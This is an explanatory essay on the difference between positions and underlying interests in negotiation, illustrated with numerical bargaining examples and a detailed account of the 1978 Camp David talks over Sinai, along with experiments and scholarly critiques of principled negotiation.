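# Positions and underlying interests in negotiations between security rivals

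## What positions and interests are

In a negotiation, a position is what a party says it demands or refuses. An interest is a need, aim or fear that makes the party take that position. A tenant who refuses to pay more than $1,500 a month has stated a position. The tenant may have an insecure job or a grievance about the boiler, and a landlord who knows which has a much better idea of what to offer. Interests can be compatible even when positions contradict each other, so negotiators who look past the demands sometimes find a deal that the demands seemed to rule out.

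Roger Fisher and William Ury built a method on this distinction in *Getting to Yes*, a short 1981 advice book that has sold millions of copies. A large part of the method, which they called principled negotiation, is bargaining over interests instead of positions. Most of the examples people learn it from involve siblings, employers and house buyers. But states that may one day fight each other also negotiate, over weapons and borders, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. It is harder to judge how useful the distinction is to these states than to siblings, and doing so requires using the terms carefully.

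### Follett's window

The idea is much older than the book. The American management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925), in *Constructive Conflict*, recalled that another reader in a small room of the Harvard Library wanted the window open, while she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where no one was sitting. The other reader wanted more air, from any window, and Follett objected only to the north wind blowing on her.

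Follett called this integration and contrasted it with two more common ways of ending a conflict: domination, where one side wins, and compromise, where each side gives something up. A half-open window, for example, is a compromise that lets in too little air for one reader and too much wind for the other. She disliked compromise because people who have given up part of what they wanted tend to come back for the rest, and the quarrel returns in another form. She thought anyone could see this in international disputes as well as industrial ones. This was her impression, not a research finding, but it explains why she thought integration was worth the effort.

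Her other, less famous example is a wage dispute in Massachusetts. The lowest-paid women in the industry were earning about $8 or $9 a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could seriously expect so large a raise at once, so the employers learned nothing about what the women really thought they should earn. The representatives had inflated their position to leave room for bargaining, and this hid the underlying interest. Follett advised negotiators to look for the real demand behind the stated one and to be open about their own. She also warned that people sometimes conceal their underlying motive on purpose and sometimes don't know it themselves, a point that later popularisers often omit.

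The solution in the window story also depended on the next room being empty and on neither reader minding the other being comfortable. If every seat next door had been taken, they would have been back to bargaining over one window. The empty room would not have helped if Follett had wanted her neighbour to be short of air.

### What counts as an interest

A party's interests include its fears as well as its wants, because a fear can also lead it to take a position, and it will give something up to have the fear eased. For example, a government might demand a strip of land on the far bank of a river because it is afraid of an attack across the water, even if it has no use for the land. Better farmland elsewhere won't satisfy that government, but an arrangement that keeps the other side's tanks well back from the river might. The textbook case is Israel's security interest in the Sinai, which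 Egypt wanted back as its own territory. A government that wrongly expects an attack will insist on the riverbank just as stubbornly as one that rightly expects it, although good information could be enough to ease the mistaken government's fear.

Interests also come in layers. Suppose a government demands a naval base to protect a shipping lane. It worries about the lane because it fears a blockade, which would be dangerous because the country imports most of its food. Each answer to "why?" brings in arrangements that the previous one left out. Only a base would meet the original demand, but an escort treaty could also protect the lane, and large grain stores would make a blockade less harmful. There is no fixed bottom layer, but a negotiator can stop asking why when another answer wouldn't change what to offer.

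Parties also have interests beyond the outcome itself. Lax and Sebenius (1986), in *Interests*, drew attention to these, which include principles, relationships and reputations. In a dispute over a reef, for example, a government may want the fish and oil around the reef, which is an interest in the outcome. It may also hold that no state should move a border by force, and would hold this even if the reef had no fish or oil nearby. It may want to stay on good terms with the other claimant, which is its largest customer. And it may worry about giving way too easily, because three other neighbours with claims of their own are watching.

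An even split of the catch could fully satisfy a state's interest in fish and still fail, because neighbouring states may take it as a sign that the state gives way easily. This is a common reason why one side refuses an offer that the other sincerely thinks is generous. Teaching notes from McGraw-Hill Education list reputation, precedent, principle and relationship as intangible stakes. The label is a bit unfortunate, because a state with a reputation for giving way can lose tangible things later.

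### When a deal is possible at all

Knowing both sides' interests isn't enough to tell whether they could reach an agreement. That also depends on each party's no-deal alternative, which is the best it can do without an agreement. (Fisher and Ury call this the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", or BATNA.) The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to its no-deal alternative.

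In an invented example, one state wants to buy gas through a pipeline that crosses its neighbour's land, and the two are negotiating an annual fee. Without a deal, the buyer would bring the gas in by ship at an extra cost of $50 million a year, so it prefers any fee below $50 million to no deal. With a deal, the neighbour would spend an extra $30 million a year to run and guard the pipeline, so it prefers any fee above $30 million to no deal. The bargaining range is every fee between $30 million and $50 million.

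If f is the fee in millions, the buyer gains 50 − f from the deal and the neighbour gains f − 30, so the two gains always add up to 20. At a fee of 40, each side gains 10. At 48, the buyer gains 2 and the neighbour gains 18. Both are better off at either fee than they would be without a deal, but they can still fight hard over how the gains are split.

Now suppose the buyer opens a new port, and the extra cost of shipping falls to $25 million. The buyer will no longer pay more than that, and the neighbour still won't take less than $30 million, so the bargaining range is empty. Listening and goodwill won't produce a fee that suits both. According to *Principled Negotiation*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, a negotiator who walks away at this point has not failed, because the aim was never agreement for its own sake.

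In either situation, the neighbour might open by demanding 80 and the buyer by offering 10. A wide or narrow gap between opening positions is therefore very weak evidence about whether a bargaining range exists.

Fears also affect the range of fees that both sides would accept. In the example with the old port, where shipping costs an extra $50 million a year, suppose the buyer fears that its neighbour will shut the valve in a crisis. It will accept that risk only if the pipeline saves it at least $25 million a year. The most it will pay therefore falls from $50 million to $25 million, below the neighbour's minimum of $30 million, and the range vanishes even though the gas, ships and guards are unchanged. But suppose storage tanks costing $3 million a year would reduce the buyer's fear enough that it would accept the risk for a saving of $5 million. It could then pay up to $42 million, so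 there would again be a range, from $30 million to $42 million. Like Follett's other window, the tanks are an option the two sides would be unlikely to think of while discussing only the fee.

Real negotiators don't have these numbers. Each side has a rough idea of its own no-deal alternative, has to guess at the other's, and has a reason to make its own sound better than it is. Between armed states, that alternative may be an arms race, which is hard to evaluate even for the government that would have to run it.

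### From pay disputes to *Getting to Yes*

The names scholars still use for the two activities in the pipeline example come from Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), a study of unions and employers. Dividing the $20 million is distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is necessarily the other's loss, according to MIT Sloan's short account of the book. Coming up with the storage tanks is integrative bargaining, which raises the total the parties have to share.

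Walton and McKersie saw a spectrum between integrative and distributive bargaining, with nearly every real negotiation somewhere in the middle and the negotiator constantly having to decide which way to lean. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015) make this point in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, objecting to the popular reading that integrative bargaining is the nice kind, distributive bargaining is the nasty kind, and negotiators are free to pick. By 2015, Sebenius had become critical of the two labels themselves, according to Indisputably, a blog on dispute resolution.

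The pipeline example shows why openness is risky. Unless the buyer admits that it fears a shut valve, no one will suggest the tanks. But by admitting this, the buyer also shows the neighbour how effective a threat the valve is. And if the buyer reveals that it could pay 42, it should expect a demand for 41. Openness that increases the total gain tends to reduce the share of whoever was open. Follett's advice to put the cards on the table therefore looks riskier here than in the library example.

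Walton and McKersie described two further processes. In attitudinal structuring, negotiators try to change how much trust and hostility there is between the sides. In intraorganizational bargaining, the members of each side negotiate among themselves over what they want. In a passage that Lipsky and colleagues quote, Walton and McKersie wrote that organisations "usually lack internal consensus about the objectives they will attempt to obtain." This applies to states at least as much as to unions. An army, a trade ministry and a legislature rarely want the same thing from a treaty, and "the state's interest" is shorthand for the outcome of the argument between them. Walton and McKersie themselves extended their theory beyond labour to international relations and civil rights.

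Fisher and Ury turned all this into advice. They retold the story of the library window, and they boiled the method down to four rules:

1. *Separate the people from the problem.* Two department heads fighting over a budget may each be afraid of losing influence. They should deal with that openly, as a matter of its own, and not let it leak into the argument about money.
2. *Focus on interests, not positions.* In the Program on Negotiation's example, one sibling wants their parents' anniversary party in a restaurant and the other wants it at home. The one has no time to cook and the other is worried about the cost, so they book a cheap restaurant.
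3. *Invent options for mutual gain.* The parties should come up with many possible arrangements before committing to any. An employer who can't raise a salary now may be able to offer a signing bonus, or a pay review tied to results.
4. *Insist on objective criteria.* Where interests really do conflict, the parties should settle the matter by a standard that neither of them controls, such as market prices, expert opinion or the law.

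Fisher and Ury didn't think every conflict would dissolve once the parties understood each other. Even after two states negotiating over a pipeline have found options that benefit both, they still have a surplus to divide, and more for one is less for the other. Fisher and Ury's fourth rule is to divide it by an objective standard, such as what comparable pipelines charge, instead of seeing who can hold out longer. People often forget this rule, and the method sounds naive without it.

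Fisher and Ury give an example involving states. During the United Nations talks on the law of the sea, India, speaking for a group of developing countries, proposed that companies pay $60 million up front for each deep-seabed mining site. The United States wanted no up-front fee. The delegates then learned of an economic model of seabed mining built by researchers at MIT. Using it, the Indian side came to see that such a large fee could keep companies from mining at all, the American side came to see that companies could afford to pay something, and both changed their positions. This depended on a standard that both sides would trust, and two parties can disagree about the standard as stubbornly as about the fee. It surely also helped that neither delegation feared the other would spend its mining revenue on weapons.

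### Security rivals

A state's security rival is another state against which it makes plans in case of war. A state can plan for a war without wanting one, and rivals may trade with each other on a huge scale while their general staffs prepare to fight. France and Germany were security rivals in 1910 but no longer are, though they still quarrel over budgets and farm policy.

In principled negotiation, each side is meant to reveal what it needs and fears. But a state that may have to fight the other side has good reason to hide its needs and fears or lie about them. The method also works best when neither side minds how much the other gains, while a rival may count part of the other's gain as its own loss.

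## How agreement is found beneath incompatible positions

Security rivals sometimes reach agreements that their opening demands seemed to rule out. Egypt and Israel fought four wars between 1948 and 1973 and signed a peace treaty in 1979. Teachers of negotiation have since treated that treaty as their best proof that principled negotiation works between states. They are partly right, and going through the method in the order a negotiator would use it makes it easier to see where.

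### From "why?" to a list of interests

The negotiator begins by asking why the other side makes its demand. LitCharts, a study guide to *Getting to Yes*, reprints Fisher and Ury's example of a house sale stuck between $300,000 and $250,000. The seller needs $300,000 to pay off a mortgage and put 20 percent down on the next house, and a bank might help with that shortage of cash. The buyer has promised their family to pay no more than $250,000 for the house. A bank can't help with that, but the buyer might pay $250,000 for the house and a separate amount for the furniture, although this alone won't close the $50,000 gap.

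Fisher and Ury advise negotiators to ask why the other side is making a demand, and to make clear that they are asking in order to understand it, because people who have to justify a position tend to dig in. Governments can also look for the answer in their embassies' reports or in what the other side has given up before. The answer may still be false, which is a serious problem between rivals.

The next step is to ask why the other side hasn't already accepted your demand. Fisher's technique was to write down, from the other leader's point of view, the consequences of saying yes and of saying no. Danny Ertel, a consultant who worked with him, describes one use of it in Bordone and colleagues' *In Memoriam* (2013), the Harvard Law Review's tributes to Fisher. The two men were advising both sides in El Salvador's civil war. President Alfredo Cristiani's government refused to discuss any reform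 until the rebels disarmed, and the rebels refused to discuss a ceasefire without reforms to the courts and elections and a commitment to redistribute land.

Fisher and Ertel charted what each side would face if it said yes or no. If the rebels said yes, they would be laying down their guns after twelve years of war and getting nothing in return, and their supporters might not go along. If they said no, they could keep fighting for a cause they believed in, and the government might give way. If Cristiani said yes, he would be rewarding violence and might face a military coup. If he said no, the army might yet do enough damage to bring the rebels back with a better offer. Refusing therefore made sense for both sides. The charts also showed each side what a better offer would have to change. The rebel leaders laughed when they saw how much trouble Cristiani would be in if he agreed, and they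 read on with interest to the proposal, which was for parallel talks on security, politics and civil society without preconditions.

Fisher and Ertel sent both sides the same memo, with the rebels' chart first. Government officials stopped reading when they reached it, and the two advisers then had more trouble entering the country. The war ended by agreement in 1992, after a military stalemate and the end of the Cold War, so little of the outcome can be credited to the memo. Still, the charts are useful because they show that a refusal can have reasons other than stubbornness.

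After getting both answers, the negotiator lists the interests on each side, including those of the people at home who could wreck a deal. Some will be shared, some different but compatible, and some opposed. Fisher and Ury warn against assuming that if we want to defend ourselves, the other side must want to attack us. They add that in many negotiations the shared and compatible interests outnumber the opposed ones. Even if they do, one opposed interest may matter more than nine small shared ones, so the negotiator also needs to estimate how much each interest matters.

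### Three kinds of option

The negotiator looks for options only at this stage. The best options serve both sides' main interests at once, like Follett's window or the storage tanks in the pipeline example. This is possible when a demand combines several things that the parties value differently. A demand for land covers the flag over it, the soil, whatever lies beneath it, and the distance the land puts between two armies. If one side cares about the flag and the other about the distance, they may be able to settle the two separately.

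Often no settlement of a single issue satisfies both sides, and they have to trade across issues. Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating over a fishing ground and the revenue from a shared customs post. A values the whole fishing ground at 8 points and all of the revenue at 2. B values them at 2 and 8. If they split each issue evenly, each state gets 5 points (4 + 1 for A and 1 + 4 for B). If A takes the whole fishing ground and B takes all the revenue, each gets 8.

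More generally, let x be A's share of the fishing ground and y its share of the revenue:

A's gain = 8x + 2y

B's gain = 2(1 − x) + 8(1 − y)

Total = 10 + 6x − 6y

The total is 10 when they split both issues evenly, 16 when each takes the issue it values more, and only 4 when each gets the one it values less. The extra 6 points come entirely from the difference in priorities. If both sides valued the two issues at 5 and 5, the total would be 10 however they divided them, and trading would gain them nothing.

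The order of the agenda or bluffing can spoil the trade. Negotiators who settle the fishing ground before they discuss the customs revenue will probably split the ground in half because that looks fair, and then split the revenue for the same reason. A may also pretend to care a great deal about the revenue so that B will concede more to get it. If B does the same with the fishing ground, each will seem to the other to have no strong preference, and they will be back to 5 each. As with the pipeline fee, the two can still haggle over the gains. For example, A could hold out for the whole fishing ground and a quarter of the revenue, which would give A 8.5 and B 6.

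The remaining kind of option is a contingent agreement, in which the terms depend on what happens later. It is useful when the parties disagree about the future. Suppose an upstream state wants to build a dam worth $15 million a year to it and needs the downstream state's consent. The downstream state thinks there is a 40 percent chance in any year that the dam will leave the river too low for irrigation and that it will lose a harvest worth $50 million. It therefore expects to lose $20 million a year and won't agree for less. The upstream state puts the chance at 5 percent and thinks $2.5 million would be fair. No flat fee can work, because the dam isn't worth $20 million a year to the upstream state.

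The upstream state could promise the downstream state $55 million for any year in which the river falls below an agreed mark at the border. The upstream state expects this to cost $2.75 million a year on average, which leaves it most of the dam's value. The downstream state expects the payments to more than cover its lost harvests. Each state therefore expects to benefit. The arrangement needs a gauge that both can read and neither can tamper with, and an upstream state that will pay when payment is due. Rivals who each expect to win a war also have very different forecasts, but they can't use the difference this way, because the loser may be unable to collect.

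### What Egypt and Israel wanted in Sinai

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967. The peninsula is mostly desert and stretches roughly 200 kilometres from the Suez Canal to the Israeli border. In Fisher and Ury's famous account, Egypt demanded every inch back and Israel insisted on keeping some of it, so no line on the map could satisfy both. But Egypt's underlying interest was sovereignty over land it regarded as its own, and Israel's was keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. The two states therefore agreed to return Sinai to Egypt and keep most of it free of Egyptian tanks.

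That account describes the treaty fairly but is misleading about how it came about, partly because the idea was not new in 1978. According to *Like Star Wars and Fiddler on the Roof* (2014), from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, Israel had already agreed in 1975 to withdraw from the strategic Giddi and Mitla passes in exchange for third-party monitoring. The United States set up a Sinai Field Mission to watch access to the passes and flew reconnaissance over them. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, treated this system as a precedent for rivals elsewhere. So Israel had accepted three years before the summit that monitoring could sometimes replace holding territory.

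President Jimmy Carter brought President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David, his retreat in Maryland, from 5 to 17 September 1978. Carter's *Personal Note*, which he wrote before they arrived, lists the Sinai issues as "settlements—airstrips—no military threat—normalization". According to Begin's account of his first evening there, in the Center for Israel Education's *The Prime Minister Reports on his conversation with President Carter*, Carter treated Israeli withdrawal to the international border as a point on which Egypt agreed, and the airfields and settlements as still open.

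Sadat then presented a very tough opening paper, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* (1978) prints in full. He demanded complete withdrawal, removal of all settlements, and compensation for war damage and for Israel's use of natural resources in the territories it had occupied. But he also offered demilitarised zones, limits on arms, and United Nations forces and early warning systems along the borders. A reader looking for interests could have found most of the eventual security arrangements in the paper. The State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings*, drawing on Carter's diary, records that Begin read it as a victor dictating terms to the defeated.

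Sadat had also given Carter three typed pages of concessions he was ready to make. Carter told the Israelis to treat the opening paper as a list of maximum demands and to tell him what they actually needed for security.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 September records some of their answers. Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan objected to handing three Israeli airfields to Egyptian civilians, because in a crisis Egypt could turn them overnight into military bases almost on Israel's border. He feared losing warning time and thought United Nations control of the airfields might address that. Defence Minister Ezer Weizman reported that Sadat was willing to keep his army in the west of Sinai, with one division and about 200 tanks between the canal and the Mitla Pass. Sadat wanted early warning posts to be reciprocal, but the Israelis would rather have none in Sinai than allow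 Egyptian ones inside Israel, so Weizman suggested American posts instead.

Weizman added that he saw no difficulty in agreeing on the security zones once Israel had decided to leave Sinai completely. Israel hadn't made that decision because it couldn't accept Sadat's demand to remove the settlements. The textbook account covers only the conflict between sovereignty and warning time, which was apparently easier to resolve than the dispute over the settlements.

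### The drafting, and the settlements

Sadat and Begin got on so badly that after the first few days Carter mostly kept them apart. He used the single negotiating text, a technique Fisher recommended, in which a third party writes a draft, asks both sides what is wrong with it, and revises it until they have no more criticisms. Each side could comment on an American document without having to make a concession to the enemy. On 13 September Carter spent more than eight hours revising the general framework with one Israeli lawyer, Aharon Barak, and one Egyptian diplomat, Osama el-Baz, and met them again that evening.

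The first Sinai draft took much less time. Carter studied his maps on 12 September and wrote the main points on a yellow pad in about half an hour. Sadat went through them in a fifteen-minute meeting and asked to change the width of the demilitarised zone and the delay before the terms took effect. Carter's *Draft Framework for a Settlement in Sinai* allowed one Egyptian division within about 50 kilometres east of the canal, and only United Nations troops and lightly armed police near the border.

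The treaty of March 1979 kept this structure. Its annex, which the CIA reprinted in *The Arab-Israeli Military Balance* (1979), set these limits:

| Zone | Location | Permitted forces |
|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, from the canal | One Egyptian mechanised infantry division: up to 22,000 personnel, 230 tanks and 126 artillery pieces |
| B | Central Sinai | Four Egyptian border battalions: up to 4,000 personnel with light weapons |
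| C | Eastern Sinai, along the border and the Gulf of Aqaba | United Nations forces and Egyptian civil police only |
| D | A strip inside Israel | Four Israeli infantry battalions: up to 4,000 personnel, with no tanks or artillery |

To attack Israel, an Egyptian army would have to move its tanks across more than 100 kilometres of the Sinai desert where the treaty barred them. Israel therefore kept much of the warning time that holding the land had given it, even after giving the land up. Egypt regained sovereignty up to the border, and it was not the only country to accept limits on its own soil, because the treaty also restricted forces in a much smaller strip on the Israeli side.

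The annex also gave Israel up to nine months to withdraw from the western part of the territory it held and up to three years to leave completely. Egypt could not remove the United Nations force on its own, because removal required the consent of both states or a Security Council vote with all five permanent members in favour. Israel had good reason to want this clause, since Egypt had ordered an earlier United Nations force out of Sinai in May 1967 and war had followed within weeks. The Soviet Union would not support a United Nations force, so Egypt, Israel and the United States created a separate one, the Multinational Force and Observers. MFO's *Construction in the Sinai* describes the rush to build the force's camps before the troops arrived in March 1982.

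The airfields needed a different solution. Dayan had wanted the Americans to take over the base at Etam, but Sadat objected to foreign bases on Arab soil. Instead, the United States agreed to build Israel two air bases in the Negev, inside its own territory. Like opening the other window in Follett's example, this met both sides' interests, but it required funding. JTA's *U.S. Firms Will Earn Profit from Negev Air Base Project* (1980) put the budget at $1.04 billion.

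The settlements nearly caused the talks to fail. Begin told Carter's national security adviser that his right eye would fall out and his right hand fall off before he agreed to dismantle any of them. Dayan was calmer and explained Israel's reasons to Carter on the evening of 11 September. He said Israel would rather accept failure than yield completely, because of politics at home and because leaving all of Sinai would set a precedent for the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured from Syria. Carter noted that his side had long suspected this but that the Israelis had never admitted it before.

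The negotiators now knew the interests behind the demand, but this didn't help very much. Sadat would be flexible about when the settlers left but not about whether they left. On 16 September he agreed that the two sides could each state their position and let the Israelis decide. Carter (1978) confirmed in a letter to Sadat that approval by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, was a prerequisite for negotiating a treaty. The Knesset voted in favour on 27 September, by 84 to 19. This spared Begin from giving the order on his own authority, which probably mattered a lot to him. But only Israel gave way on the substance, and nobody found an arrangement that let the settlers stay and satisfied Egypt.

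### Was it the interests, or was it Carter?

One rival explanation is that the Americans bought the treaty. In his *Letter to Six Congressional Committee Chairmen on the Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, Carter (1979) asked for $4.8 billion over three years, on top of regular aid. Israel would get $3 billion, made up of $800 million in grants for the air bases and $2.2 billion in military credit. Egypt would get $1.5 billion in military credit and $300 million in economic aid. Congress authorised these amounts in July in the *Special International Security Assistance Act of 1979*.

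Money certainly widened the bargaining range, but the shape of the treaty is hard to explain by money alone. Egypt did not sell its sovereignty over Sinai, and Israel did not accept tanks near its border for cash. Each kept what it cared about most, and much of the money Israel received went to relocating things it would otherwise have lost. Still, it is hard to believe that Israel would have given up the airfields without replacements, and rivals without a rich ally can't count on getting any.

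A second explanation is pressure. In *Camp David*, Princen (1991) asked whether a powerful mediator can help the parties solve their problem or can only strike a separate deal with each. Princen concluded that Carter wanted to be a facilitator and believed that people could overcome a conflict if they understood each other, but that the presidency forced him into ordinary power politics. In Princen's view, this explains the treaty more than anything else does.

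The day-by-day record contains plenty of evidence that Carter put pressure on both sides. On 15 September Sadat decided to go home, and Carter talked him out of it. The next day Carter went through everything Sadat would gain from success and lose from failure. He had earlier explained the consequences of failure to Dayan as well. According to the Center for Israel Education's *Memorandum of Israeli Delegation Consultation with US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (2018), Sadat trusted Carter to put pressure on the Israelis. Such pressure makes each side's no-deal alternative worse, because the party that walks out also damages its relations with Washington. It can push a state into an agreement it would otherwise refuse, but it doesn't help the parties work out specific terms, such as where tanks may be stationed.

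The Americans also tried reassurance. The State Department's *Draft Memorandum of Conversation* records that on 15 September Secretary of State Cyrus Vance raised the possibility of a mutual security treaty with Israel. Dayan opposed it because he expected others to use the guarantee to argue that Israel could now safely compromise on its borders. If a state's fear supports its claim to territory, an offer to remove the fear also threatens the claim, and the list-and-options method does not obviously account for this.

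Perhaps the most serious rival explanation is that Egypt was changing sides. Safty (1991), in *Sadat's Negotiations with the United States and Israel*, argued that Sadat must have known the American-sponsored peace required a strategic alliance with the United States and Israel that would diminish Egypt's traditional role in the Arab world. On this reading, the zones and monitors were details of a realignment that had begun years earlier. In its act, Congress justified the aid partly by Egypt's shift away from Soviet weapons.

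In October 1979 the CIA circulated a joint judgement by American intelligence agencies that the loss of Egypt, the largest Arab military power, would leave Israel overwhelmingly superior to the remaining Arab states and might encourage it to strike harder at them. The peace treaty thus gave Israel far more than warning time in the desert. Egypt accepted this because it wanted Sinai more than it wanted to keep Israel weak. The Center for Israel Education (2025) says that Sadat supported Palestinian self-determination and a comprehensive peace but was willing to set both aside when they delayed the recovery of Sinai.

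The textbook reading can be tested against 1971, when Egypt wanted sovereignty and Israel wanted security, just as they did in 1978. That February, Sadat told a United Nations envoy that Egypt was ready for a peace agreement if Israel withdrew. Israel replied that it would not return to the lines of 1967, and no treaty followed. The main change by 1978 was that both countries had more to lose without an agreement. Israel had learned from the 1973 war that holding Sinai didn't prevent an attack, and Egypt had learned that it could not retake the peninsula by force. Sadat had also moved closer to the United States.

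The difference between Egypt's interest in sovereignty and Israel's interest in warning time therefore explains the agreement's form much better than its timing. Carter's mediation, American aid and Egypt's realignment toward the United States made both governments want a deal badly enough at that moment, and the arrangement of zones in Sinai gave them one that both could sign. William Quandt, who worked on the talks for Carter, wrote in a 1980s chapter, since put online by Brookings (2016), that both states had respected the essence of the treaty but that the result was a cold peace. That is about what one should expect from an agreement designed to reduce the military threat from tanks.

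### Why the West Bank stayed unsettled

At the same summit, the same people and mediator also negotiated over the West Bank and Gaza. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dayan told the Americans on 12 September that an agreement on these territories was well within reach but one on Sinai was not, and he suggested keeping the first so that they would leave with something. The Sinai talks proved more successful. The summit produced one framework for an Egyptian-Israeli treaty and another for Palestinian self-rule, but the Center for Israel Education notes that nobody put the second into practice until after the Oslo Accords of 1993.

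The drafters agreed on a text partly by postponing the hard questions, which were most of what the two peoples were fighting about. Carter told Sadat that they would have to delay decisions on the permanent borders of the West Bank, the permanent status of its Arab inhabitants and the status of Jerusalem.

The interests were also different. In Stein's *Conversation of Moshe Dayan and Ezer Weizman With Cyrus Vance* (2026), a record of a meeting on 7 September, the Israeli side explains that Jews should be able to buy land and live in the West Bank, that this is "not just a security issue", and that Sadat doesn't seem to understand the difference from Sinai. Warning posts and empty zones can replace land that a state holds for safety, but not land that it wants its people to live on. When another people wants to live on that land too and to govern it, asking why each side holds its position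 uncovers a deeper conflict.

Neither the Palestinians nor Jordan took part in the Camp David talks. Egypt didn't claim the West Bank, but it wanted to recover Sinai, which was its own territory. In terms of the two-issue example, Egypt could give way to Israel on the West Bank in return for gains in Sinai, and the losses fell largely on people who weren't represented there. Mahmood's *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised* describes the agreements as unacceptable to the Arab world and the later talks on the Palestinians' future as a failure.

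### What experiments and comparisons add

One case can't show how often negotiators miss agreements they could have reached. Psychologists have tried to measure this by inventing negotiations. They give each of two people a private sheet showing how many points every possible outcome is worth to that person, let them bargain, and compare the result with the best one available.

In *Social Perception in Negotiation* (1990), Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie had pairs of people bargain over several issues and estimate what each outcome was worth to the other person. Most began by assuming that the other person's interests were the exact opposite of their own, though the researchers had designed the task so that they weren't. Those who corrected this mistake usually did so within the first few minutes and tended to earn more, but many never corrected it. A person who believes that every issue matters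 equally to both sides has no reason to look for a trade across issues, and so gets no evidence that one exists.

People can miss even identical interests. Thompson and Dennis Hrebec's *Lose-Lose Agreements in Interdependent Decision Making* (1996) reviewed 32 experiments that included an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. People failed to notice this about half the time, and in about a fifth of cases they settled on an outcome that both liked less. This probably happens because each side assumes the other wants the opposite and offers to meet halfway. That is a good reason for negotiators to ask each other what they want, at least when neither has a reason to lie.

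Caring about the other side also helps, unless negotiators find it easy to give way. Carsten De Dreu, Laurie Weingart and Seungwoo Kwon (2000), in *Influence of Social Motives on Integrative Negotiation*, combined 28 studies comparing negotiators who wanted both sides to do well with negotiators who cared only about themselves. Except when they gave way easily, the first group solved more problems, fought less and earned more in total. Two considerate people without firm needs of their own will probably split everything, which in the two-issue example forgoes 6 available points. The finding therefore supports being stubborn about interests and flexible about how to meet them, which was roughly Sadat's approach to the Sinai settlements.

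Officials in rival states probably make the same mistake, since they are people too and hostility gives them more reason to assume that the other side wants the opposite. But states employ whole departments to study each other, while a student has only an hour and a sheet of paper. The more important limit is in the design. The experimenters built in the compatible interests, so the results show how often people overlook a good agreement that exists, but don't show how often one exists between rival states. The students also don't answer to a parliament, and their opponents can't use what they gain in the exercise to attack them later.

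Terrence Hopmann reviewed research on international negotiations in *Two Paradigms of Negotiation* (1995). He found that diplomats spend much more time on positional bargaining than on joint problem solving, but that problem solving tends to go with better agreements, and hard bargaining with stalemate. In *Explaining Negotiation Outcomes* (2009), Cynthia Irmer and Daniel Druckman compared 26 peace negotiations and also found that talks with more problem solving ended in more comprehensive settlements, even after they accounted for features of the setting.

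These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way. Governments that have already decided they want an agreement can be frank about their needs in a way that governments preparing to fight cannot. Weizman knew how few tanks Sadat would accept in Sinai because Sadat had told him in Salzburg in July 1978, two months before the summit. By then Sadat had already gone to Jerusalem to address the Knesset and was looking for a way out of the war with Israel.

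## What stated positions do

Sadat got the Israeli settlements out of Sinai by stating a position and refusing to move from it. His success fits poorly with Fisher and Ury's advice to look behind positions to the interests underlying them. They thought that arguing over positions takes too long, leads to unwise agreements and damages the relationship between the parties. Governments still state positions, and some of their reasons are good.

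### What a government gains by naming its terms

Suppose a government announces that it won't sign a border treaty unless its neighbour keeps all artillery at least 40 kilometres from the capital. Its interest is to protect the capital from shelling. It could have announced only that interest and left the distance open. Fisher and Ury accept specific proposals, but they want negotiators to offer them as examples of what would meet an interest, not as terms they can't change.

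Being stuck can be useful, however. A government that has told its voters "40 kilometres" will look weak if it signs for 30. The neighbour knows this, so it has less reason to hold out for 30. A government that has only asked to be safe from shelling could accept 30 and say it was satisfied. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the point that negotiators often gain power from being visibly unable to concede. Schelling also saw the danger that both sides may commit themselves to incompatible distances.

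The neighbour can also use the figure to work out what it would have to do. Its generals can draw a circle on a map and count the batteries they would need to move. If they know only that the other side wants to feel safe, they may move the batteries and find that the other side still feels unsafe.

A figure such as 40 kilometres lets people at home agree on a demand without agreeing on the reasons for it. The army may want 40 kilometres because of the range of the neighbour's guns, while a nationalist party wants it because that distance takes in a town with a famous shrine. Both can support the demand, so a negotiator who insists that the government give one reason for it could start a quarrel that brings the government down.

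Once there is a treaty, a satellite can show whether a gun is 35 kilometres from the capital, but no instrument can show whether the neighbour still wants to threaten the capital. This is surely why the Sinai annex limited Egypt's tanks rather than asking Egypt to respect Israel's need for warning time.

Even so, 40 kilometres may be the wrong demand. If the neighbour buys guns with a range of 60 kilometres and places them at 41 kilometres, it has complied with the treaty, but the capital is exposed again. A government needs to know its own interest to choose a figure that will protect it, so the case for stating positions does not justify failing to think about interests first.

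### White, McCarthy and Provis

James White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, reviewed *Getting to Yes* in 1984 and complained that it relied on anecdotes, explained away many of the most troublesome parts of negotiating, and contained too little about distributive bargaining. Fisher replied in the same journal that he and Ury had set out to give advice, and that the parties can treat dividing a surplus as a shared problem. He also acknowledged that the book was imperfect.

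Fisher's answer is incomplete. In the pipeline example, the buyer and its neighbour can treat dividing $20 million as a shared problem, but if one gets $11 million, the other still gets $9 million. This approach may make them politer and quicker, and may lead them to an objective standard, but each still has a reason to understate how far it would compromise. White was right that the book leaves out much of what negotiators do, but he did not show that looking for interests is a mistake. A negotiator who haggles well over the fee still loses if nobody thinks of the storage tanks.

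In a 1985 article, William McCarthy, a British scholar of industrial relations, listed eight points on which he agreed with *Getting to Yes* before raising his doubts. He thought the book made too much of long-term relationships, since some situations call for immediate action. He was not convinced that negotiators can do without trust, or that they should avoid extreme opening demands. He disagreed most about power, arguing that the parties are sometimes in a struggle that one of them needs to win, and that the book had little to offer a negotiator in that situation. Roger Fisher, who co-wrote the book, agreed in part, writing that it "probably overstates the case against positional bargaining."

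McCarthy had unions and employers in mind, and they normally have to work together again after a strike. Rival states can do without each other for decades, so his objection applies more strongly to them. But he established only that a party in a power struggle may need to stand firm. If both sides reason this way, they can go through a long strike or a war and end up with terms that were available at the start.

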